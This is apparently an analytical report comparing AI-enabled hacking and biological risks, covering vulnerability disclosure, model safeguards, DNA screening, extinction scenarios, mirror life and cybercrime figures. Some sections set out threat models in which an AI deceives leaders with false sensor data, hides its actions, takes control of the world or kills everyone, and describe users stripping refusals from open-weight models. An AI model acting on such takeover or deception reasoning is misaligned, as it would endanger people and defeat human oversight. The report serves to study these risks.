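The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Some of those reports were recent, and the industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public. Anthropic also warns that "patched" means only that the maintainers have released a fix, and many users may not have installed it.

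People's time is the main constraint. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They judged 94% of the flaws they checked to be real. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using a Claude security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

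VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629. It compares those 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Still, 12% of reported flaws is a low share to have fixed after seven months.

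VulnCheck's complaint about wasted effort is stronger. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. One project can't show how accurate the reports are overall, but every false one wastes a volunteer's time.

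Findings marked as duplicates also rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. If other people found many of these flaws independently, attackers could probably find them too, which makes it more important to patch them quickly.

So far VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. The count doesn't show which, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

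Anthropic has since tried to widen access without helping attackers. In October, it began letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access, each less restricted than the last. On a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for teams approved to test security by attacking systems with permission. It completed 34 of the tasks for those teams. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on checking who the user is, because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking one may ask for the same thing.

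### Would safeguards or a head start stop a worm?

Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about two policies for an AI system that could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, comparing each with an open-weight release without safeguards.

Under the first policy, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and adds protections against attempts to trick it. The second policy gives Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three groups of vetted bug hunters unrestricted use of the model for four months. During that time, the public gets only the version with safeguards. After that, anyone can download the model without them.

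The median respondent expected either policy to reduce the chance of a worm costing more than $10 billion, but respondents disagreed strongly about the size of the effect, and some thought it would be small. Halstead and Righetti found no consensus on which policy would work better.

The respondents' reasons are more useful than the medians. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and feared that sophisticated ones would steal the model and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders have so much software to protect. Some thought releasing the model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

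Project Glasswing supports the doubts about timing. Seven months after it began, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Four months is also less than the 6 to 12 months that Halstead and Righetti think defenders need before safer new software starts to replace the old. But Firefox shows that a well-staffed organisation can fix hundreds of flaws within weeks, and the four companies in the survey question make much of the software that a worm would have to infect.

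### Preventing a biological attack

Amodei's first line of defence is the AI model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons. Because some users can trick any model, Anthropic also runs a *classifier*, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. On some models, classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that competitors could remove theirs to save money, and when he wrote, nothing required them to keep using classifiers.

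Refusals by AI models may hinder defenders less in biology than in hacking. Ordinary programmers often need to find flaws in their own code. Few people need help making a virus, though vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), bioengineering researcher Kaelber argues that stronger chatbot safeguards would probably be less effective at preventing biological threats than cyberattacks.

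He writes that specialised biological models, not chatbots, are the most important tools for designing viruses. This applies mainly to skilled attackers. A beginner would still need a general model to explain the work, and in Righetti's risk model, beginners account for most of the risk that AI adds.

Defenders may also be able to stop an attack when the attacker orders materials. Suppliers that make DNA to order for laboratories can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before filling it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people. The study shows that the checks were weak, but the buyer might still have been unable to cause an epidemic, because turning DNA into a working virus takes considerable skill.

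When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no US federal law required suppliers to screen orders. He supports such a law in addition to safeguards on AI models, not as a replacement for them. Unlike those safeguards, screening works whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. But a determined buyer can get around screening by finding one supplier that doesn't do it.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that the research organisation RAND proposed in August. They include making materials harder to get, watching for signs of misuse, and restricting the most dangerous biological data and tools to legitimate scientists. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, is more concerned about open-source tools and data than about those that drug companies already keep private. Restricting the open-source ones could slow medical research.

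Much of this is still at the planning stage. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) call practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats "underdeveloped".

### Detecting and stopping an epidemic

If prevention fails, defenders have to notice the outbreak and respond before it grows too large. Amodei argues that a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. He expects much of the damage to happen before most responses could begin.

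If infections in a hypothetical outbreak doubled every five days, 100 cases would become 6,400 in a month. Health workers who noticed the outbreak at 100 cases might be able to trace everyone involved, but at 6,400 they probably couldn't. Early detection is therefore very valuable, and AI might help by picking out unusual patterns in hospital records or laboratory results.

Optimists reply that AI speeds up defence as well. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) adds AI to the commission's list of technology priorities and calls for investment in AI-enabled disease monitoring, diagnosis, and vaccine and drug development. Kaelber goes further and argues that AI biology tools are on track to produce cures before they produce harms. By his account, even the best methods for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target succeeded about once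 in a thousand attempts in 2022, but by 2025, with AI, about half of the designs worked. A small team can now make progress that would once have taken too many failed experiments.

That improvement helps attackers too, and designing a vaccine is often the quick part. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Designing it in an hour with AI would have saved only a couple of days. To save months, AI would have to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution. Software has a similar delay, because writing a patch takes less time than getting everyone to install it.

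Preparation can avoid some of the delay. Kaelber thinks AI can't yet invent a wholly new virus, so he wants defence to concentrate on known viruses. Governments could develop and stockpile vaccines and drugs against the most likely ones in advance, much as a software company can fix a flaw before releasing its product. But he also thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses to evade drugs, which could make part of the stockpile useless.

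Good masks and air cleaning can protect against a new airborne virus as well as a known one. Amodei suggests research into far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that disinfects air. These measures have to be in place early, though. Installing lamps or filters in millions of buildings would take years, and masks work only if people have and wear them.

Preparation may also prevent some attacks. RAND treats public health readiness as a deterrent, because an attacker who expects an outbreak to fail has less reason to start one. This might deter a government but is less likely to deter an unstable person acting alone.

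### What open-weight models do to safeguards

An open-weight model removes much of the protection described so far. Users can retrain it to stop refusing, and they can run it without the developer's classifier. Nobody can check who they are or ban them.

When a model that can hack is released to the public, defenders get it as well as attackers. Even a company that Anthropic or OpenAI would never have approved for special access can use it to search its own code for flaws. The danger is greatest just after release, when attackers can use the model against flaws that nobody has patched yet. Repairing flaws before release is always worthwhile, because a flaw fixed everywhere stays fixed however good the next model is.

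In biology, an open-weight model helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers, but vaccines can't be delivered over the internet like software patches. Delaying the release by a year helps only if governments spend that year on vaccines, monitoring and cleaner air. Amodei expects safeguards to be the main defence against biological attacks until technology shifts the balance towards defence, so losing them would matter more in biology than in hacking.

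Many biological design tools are already open-source, so this loss has partly happened. A capable open-weight chatbot would guide people who can't use those tools by themselves. DNA screening and outbreak response would still work against these users, which is a strong reason to improve both before such a model exists.

### Does defence change the order?

Defences that halved the risk in both fields would leave their ranking unchanged. At $3 million per life, Righetti's estimate of the harm that AI adds through epidemics is $36 billion a year, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion for worms. If defences against worms did not improve, biological defences would have to cut that $36 billion by 72% to match the top of the worm range, and by 97% to match the bottom.

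Several imperfect defences could achieve the first of these. Suppose that safeguards stop half of the added attacks, DNA screening stops half of the rest, and a faster response halves the deaths from any epidemic that still occurs. Only an eighth of the added harm would remain:

$36 billion × ½ × ½ × ½ = $4.5 billion a year

That is within the range for worms, so biology would no longer clearly rank first. The calculation assumes that attackers who get past one defence are no more likely than others to get past the next, but an attacker skilled enough to evade an AI company's safeguards is probably also better at evading DNA screening. If an open-weight model made the safeguards useless, the remaining harm would double to $9 billion.

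Defence could also temporarily change the risk ranking. AI now finds software flaws faster than people can patch them, while the strongest general models still have safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If software becomes safer over the next few years and open-weight models become good enough to guide a beginner through laboratory work, the gap between biology and hacking would widen again.

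## Which ability could cause human extinction?

Biology offers a more direct route to human extinction than hacking, but even an extremely deadly disease would probably leave survivors. Hacking almost certainly couldn't kill everyone by itself, though it might help start a larger disaster.

### Why killing almost everyone isn't extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) groups together events that kill all or almost all humans. But killing almost everyone may not cause extinction, because survivors can have descendants. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

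| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, humanity might recover even from a disaster that killed 99.9999% of people, leaving about 8,000. The survivors would have far better prospects together in one fertile valley than scattered across every continent.

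Many of the survivors would be people the disaster never reached, such as those on remote islands, at polar research stations or in submarines. Making a disease deadlier wouldn't help it reach them. The worst epidemics described in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

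In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break one path to extinction into four steps: an AI-related hazard does real damage, the damage spreads on a huge scale, people fail to stop it, and the survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to live. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. Tests of hacking and biology provide evidence only about the early steps.

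### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon examined the later steps in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate heating of the climate, and set aside whether it would try.

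The team found that nuclear war would fall short of causing extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. Soot from burning cities would also block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. But the team concluded that even if an AI aimed the weapons at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

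These comparisons don't prove that people would survive, because nobody knows exactly how much soot humanity could endure. But other research also suggests that some people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, leaving about 3 billion. Another research team expects less soot and a milder winter.

The RAND team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard about the pandemic, so an AI would have to find some way to infect or kill them. The team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, "but we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's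 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive extra carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but factories can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people.

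The study calls this "a true extinction threat" but is unclear about what AI would contribute. The plan's weakness is that an attacker would have to hide a large chemical industry, and its effects on the atmosphere, from everyone with a reason to stop it. Hacking might help with that if the attacker could falsify monitoring data, but skill at biology wouldn't.

An attacker could also combine methods. For example, a disease wouldn't need to kill as large a share of people if nuclear strikes followed it. Any survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

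According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to keep its actions hidden;
- a way to keep working after the people who maintain it had died.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any one of these four would fail to cause human extinction. Expert knowledge of biology or hacking could help with some of them, but a chatbot that only answers a scientist's questions has none.

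RAND found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone was deliberately seeking it. A person could have that aim, but hardly anyone ever has. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, wanted its own several thousand members to survive.

The last requirement seems too strict for the climate scenario, because gases already in the air would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. It makes more sense for disease, where something has to track down the survivors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate, includes an optimist's similar argument that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would stop working if civilisation collapsed, while some people would survive. This argument will weaken as robots become able to run power stations and repair computers.

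### Could an AI take control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risk, replied in 2025 that RAND had missed the most important danger. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered.

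The Observatory argued that an AI could take power in a similar way, by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The AI might also manipulate what people believe or pay them to do its work. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, without needing one decisive weapon. The Observatory also objected that a highly capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied.

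Both objections have merit. Ruling out one weapon, or even three, doesn't rule out the rest, and killing everyone slowly would take much less destructive power than killing everyone at once. An AI in control would also have time to meet RAND's hardest requirement, because it could have people build the machines that would later replace them.

The Dutch example supports only part of the argument. Germany had already invaded with a large army, and the occupation ended after five years with most Dutch people still alive. The Observatory's scenario requires an AI that gains control of the whole world, keeps it and then wants people dead. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of control and extinction as separate outcomes, since humanity might survive indefinitely under an AI it couldn't overrule.

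It is also hard to test such a scenario or estimate its probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to offer few concrete scenarios or risk models. RAND's study is more specific, but it can't set an upper limit on the risk from an AI that takes power first. For such an AI, biology and hacking would matter mostly as ways to gain or keep power.

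### How much of the danger is biological?

Disease may be the only workable route to extinction in the near term if nuclear war would leave survivors and secret gas factories seem far-fetched. Proponents of this view challenge sceptics to name a better plan than releasing pathogens and then attacking whoever is left.

David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both biological and AI risks, doubts that AI-assisted misuse of biology could cause extinction in the near term. He argues that few groups are sophisticated enough to try, and that biology is hard even with AI's help. He finds it very implausible that these groups would discover something ten times worse than natural diseases, and he expects the same AI tools to speed up defences. He worries more about AI far beyond human level, but thinks it would have so many ways to harm humanity that blocking one of them would make little difference.

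The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because how much of the extinction risk comes from disease is a separate question from how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.01% over the next few years, nearly all of it from disease, and 5% in later decades, with a tenth of that from disease. Disease would then be almost all of the near-term risk but only about a tenth of the total.

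Manheim's comparison with natural diseases is open to question. Evolution favours pathogens that spread well, and killing every host doesn't help them spread. Natural diseases are therefore a poor guide to the worst disease someone could design. But nobody has shown that a disease could kill everyone.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has moved closer to the sceptics. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he writes that even exotic biological threats now seem unlikely to cause extinction directly. Keeping apart can protect people from a disease that spreads only from person to person, so killing everyone might require one that people could also catch from soil or dust.

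He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from indirect routes. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilisation, or an AI might use disease as part of an attempt to take over. He finds these harder to rule out, but isn't confident about how the risk divides between direct and indirect routes.

Isolation protects people only if they know there is a disease to avoid. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Snyder-Beattie pointed out that HIV circulated for more than 50 years before scientists discovered it. A disease that spread unnoticed might reach places that would otherwise have closed their borders.

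Defenders have one large advantage because they can prevent extinction without protecting most people. If 10 million people, about one in 800, stayed safe, the species would survive even if everyone else died. Snyder-Beattie believes that existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household against even the worst pathogens he considers, and that today's philanthropic budgets might be enough to equip tens of millions of people. Those people would still depend on a collapsing society for food, water and electricity.

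### Mirror life

The best-known candidate for causing a disease that people could catch from their surroundings is *mirror life*, a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, while mirror life would use the opposite forms.

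Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so those of humans, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror ones. Infections could then spread through farms and forests as well as cities, and people might have to protect themselves whenever they went outside.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a small initial population of mirror organisms could spread widely and do irreversible damage. It calls for governments to act before anyone makes the first one, because it may be impossible to contain afterwards.

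The timescale for creating mirror life is uncertain. Kalra and colleagues cite experts who think it could happen within the next few decades, while BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* gives an expert estimate of 10 to 30 years. Laboratories have made some mirror molecules, but not the complex machinery a mirror cell would need. Nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, far more than any terrorist group is known to have spent on biological weapons.

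These estimates put mirror life beyond the next five years, but AI could bring it closer. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* quotes a prediction by Amodei that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. A tenfold speed-up would turn 10 to 30 years of work into one to three. The real speed-up will probably be smaller, since AI can't make most experiments run ten times faster, but estimates based on the past pace of research could still be badly wrong.

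Scientists also disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that there isn't strong evidence they could evade immune systems. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, provoked strong immune responses. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror cells.

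A short chain of amino acids is much simpler than a living bacterium, so those studies don't settle the matter. Antibiotics might not be enough even if they worked. Snyder-Beattie estimates that total US antibiotic production could cover only about a tenth of the country's population, and people might need to take the drugs every day for life. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10%, but no higher than 80%.

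Most of the scientists who once hoped to make mirror bacteria now oppose making them. Snyder-Beattie thinks this has reduced the chance that mirror bacteria cause human extinction from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. They would make a poor weapon because they would threaten whoever released them. Snyder-Beattie worries more that ordinary research will bring the necessary parts within reach, and that people will then use AI to learn how to put them together.

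### Can hacking cause extinction?

Hacking poses no threat comparable to mirror life. 80,000 Hours judges that even the most damaging cyberattacks wouldn't come close to causing extinction. They can cut off electricity, payments and hospital care, but hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity. A permanent failure of modern farming and transport might starve billions, but some people would still be able to feed themselves.

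80,000 Hours thinks any extinction risk from hacking would come from the access it gives to something more dangerous, such as nuclear or biological weapons.

The RAND study describes three ways that AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. Hacking could help with the last two, but the attacker would have to get past both the technical safeguards and the people who check a warning before acting on it. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, which shows that human judgement can stop a war, but also that a lot may depend on one person.

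Humanity would probably survive a nuclear war caused by hacking, so hacking is a weak route to extinction this way, but a serious route to mass death. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, hacking would need to raise the yearly chance of one by only about 1 in 400,000 to match, in expected deaths, the 12,000 a year that AI adds in Righetti's lone-attacker model.

A second indirect route is the collapse of infrastructure. GovAI's power grid study found that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million Americans would be exceptionally hard to cause. To threaten the species, attackers would have to cut power across most of the world and stop engineers on every continent from restoring it for months or years. An AI running the attack would need electricity too. Even if the attack succeeded, the communities that depend least on modern technology would have the best chance of surviving, so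 the step from global blackout to extinction is the least likely part of this route.

Hackers could also break into laboratories, where they might steal research on dangerous pathogens or take over automated equipment. They would still need to turn stolen research into a virus, and most automated laboratories need people to supply materials and handle what they produce. More automation would make that work easier, but the result would still be a disease, which would have as much difficulty reaching isolated people as one made without hacking.

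### Forecasts of extinction by cause

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction from several causes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 169 people took part, including 89 superforecasters. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

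The table shows the superforecasters' median estimates for the period up to 2100. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters rated nuclear weapons the most likely cause of catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. The last column is rough because it divides one median by another, but they evidently thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely to kill everyone than a nuclear war or an engineered disease. That fits RAND's view that extinction would require something to keep pursuing the survivors.

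Specialists gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, at 3% for AI and 1% for engineered disease. Their estimate for disease was 100 times the superforecasters'. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on extinction risk, so these experts may have been more worried than specialists in general.

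The disease estimates also came from a separate survey, because the organisers feared that discussing the question in the main tournament could spread dangerous information. The forecasters therefore had less chance to test each other's reasoning about disease.

All of these estimates are old by the standards of AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI, although neither group necessarily underestimated that risk, which depends on much more than the pace of AI.

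Other estimates use different definitions. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His definition includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie estimated a 1–3% chance that a biological catastrophe would threaten human survival within our lifetimes.

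More recent figures are mostly for AI as a single cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10–25% from Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people who give such estimates mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton has said that anyone who estimates these probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

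None of these forecasts gives a separate figure for hacking. They also can't show exactly how much biology matters, because an AI that killed everyone with an engineered virus could count as an AI disaster, a biological one or both.

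## Which ability harms the most individuals today?

Hacking has hurt more people so far than biology has, although biology ranks higher on most estimates of expected deaths and on the risk of extinction. Online crime takes money or privacy from millions of people every year, but as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly reported a victim of a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

Much online crime relies on deception (imitating people or persuading them of something false) rather than hacking. For example, a criminal might use AI to clone a woman's voice, then phone her mother to ask for money. Hacking and deception often go together, since stolen personal details make a lie more convincing. Counting the victims of either is much easier than telling how many of them AI helped to harm.

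### What cybercrime costs in an ordinary year

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total covers hacking and online fraud, and includes money stolen, cleanup after attacks and spending on prevention.

Lukosiute and colleagues first compared 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated from other people's data. The estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest, from a 2018 RAND model, was $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world economy. That model used a database of unusually costly attacks and assumed that every business in an industry would lose the same share of its revenue as the victims had. Averaging in numbers like that would have made the result worse, so they built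 their own estimate from the three kinds of evidence they trusted most.

In a British government survey of 2,180 companies, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered harm, and the worst incident cost the harmed companies £8,260 on average.

average cost per company = 43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £570, or about $726

They tripled this figure to allow for each company's other incidents, multiplied it by 1.4 million British companies, and scaled it up to cover the public sector and then the world. The result was about $200 billion. The tripling is a guess, because the survey covered only the cost of each company's worst incident.

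The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of online crime. Adjusting for inflation, other crimes and the rest of the world gave roughly another $200 billion. However, the calculation assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals, while a table gives their share as 14%. With 14%, individuals would lose about $440 billion a year and the total would be about $740 billion, which is still within the stated range.

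The last $100 billion is half of the world's yearly spending on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost they had already counted.

In the 2020 survey, the shares of adults who were victims of each of the six crimes add up to about 5%, or 13.6 million Americans a year. The true number is lower because some people were victims of more than one crime. Most victims lost little. The most common crime, taking payment for goods that never arrived, cost its victims $117 on average, while victims of bank and card fraud lost about $3,500.

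The $500 billion figure leaves out stolen trade secrets, lost business, deaths, psychological trauma and damage to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues think these harms may well exceed everything they counted. They also leave out the suffering of people forced to commit the fraud. They cite United Nations estimates that criminals may be holding about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams, often under threat of violence. AI could reduce this forced labor by doing the work more cheaply, or increase it by making each captive more profitable.

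### How little AI would have to add

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, an AI-driven increase of only 0.2% to 2% would add $1 billion to $10 billion, the range Halstead and Righetti estimated for AI-enabled worms. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, about as much as Righetti's headline figure for epidemics started by lone attackers. At his lower value of $3 million per life, a 7% increase would match the epidemic figure.

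Ordinary crime could therefore close the dollar gap between hacking and biology without any single disaster. But much of the $500 billion comes from fraud, so only part of it can be attributed to hacking. Theft also transfers money without destroying it, whereas nothing makes up for a death.

Lukosiute and colleagues don't estimate how much AI has added, and they couldn't do so from their data. When the total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, nobody would notice an extra $10 billion. The percentage increase is just as uncertain, since $10 billion is 10% of the lowest estimate but only 1% of the highest. AI also helps banks and security companies stop crime, so it could even have reduced the total. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in how many people scam centres use.

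### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping to find a surge of flaws, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both reports can be true because the attackers in the NCSC's assessment were mostly using old weaknesses.

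Looking for them had become faster and cheaper. Attackers had taken up AI software that security professionals use to test their clients' networks, and were running it on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin's account of the NCSC's findings, these tools search more exhaustively than a person would and adjust immediately after a failed attempt. They can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The tools are also noisy, so a defender who is watching can spot them easily, at least until someone designs quieter ones. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

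The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, describes similar attacks on organisations around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) The targets included government and law enforcement, and the attackers automated most of the work, from exploring a network to copying its data. The FBI didn't name the agencies or say who was responsible, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Officials blamed technical faults, rather than attacks, for most of the outages that disrupted Microsoft services and federal agencies in the preceding weeks.

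The British and American agencies are confident that attackers used AI but vague about how many people they harmed. In Japan, the number of people harmed is clearer than whether attackers used AI. Companies there must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission about a data breach within three to five days of discovering it. The commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 for all of September, about 10 a day. The commission received 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year.

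The number of people affected by these breaches adds up to about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because many people are counted more than once. The total also omits banks and telephone companies, which don't report to the commission in the same way. A few large breaches account for much of the total. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that four of the 830 October cases affected more than 10 million people each, and 588 affected fewer than 100,000.

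Observers suspect that AI helped with many of the breaches in Japan, but nobody has published a count. The number of reports may also exaggerate the number of attacks, since one break-in at a cloud provider can force many of its customers to file reports. A fivefold jump in the daily rate still needs some explanation, and its timing fits the British and American warnings.

### Fraud, extortion and false images

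The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count internet crime complaints that mentioned AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of that. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the main techniques as cloned voices, invented social media profiles, forged identity documents, and fake videos of celebrities or relatives.

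HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses for the year. AI featured in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss was about $40,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $21,000 overall. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't prove that AI makes fraud more costly.

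The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Someone who hears a good imitation of a grandson's voice may never learn that it was fake, and most victims never complain to the FBI. If only one in ten does, the rate Lukosiute and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, Americans lost around $9 billion to AI-linked fraud in 2025. That total includes some losses that would have happened without AI, because some of the victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call.

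Deception costs Americans much more than hacking does. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, puts 2025 losses at $8.6 billion for investment scams, $3 billion for email impersonation of a boss or supplier, and $2.1 billion for fake technical support. Its two categories of data breach cost about $1.7 billion, an eighth of the total for those three scams. Hacking also contributes to some of the fraud losses, because fraudsters often buy stolen data or take over a real email account.

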